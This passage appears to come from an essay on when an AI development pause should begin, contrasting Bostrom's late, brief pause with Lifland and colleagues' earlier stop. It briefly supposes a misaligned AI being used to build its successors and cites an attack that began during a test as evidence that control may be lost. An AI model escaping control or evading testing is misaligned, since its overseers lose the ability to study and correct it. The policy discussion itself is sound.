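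Even people who favour a pause disagree about when it should begin. Bostrom thinks the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, so researchers can study the real system. In one version of his model, they test it repeatedly and launch it sooner if it passes. Lifland and colleagues want to stop earlier, because a company could use a misaligned AI to develop its successors without releasing it to the public. Bostrom's later pause would be safer only if researchers could keep control of the system while they studied it. The Hugging Face attack, which began during a test, is a reason to doubt that they could.
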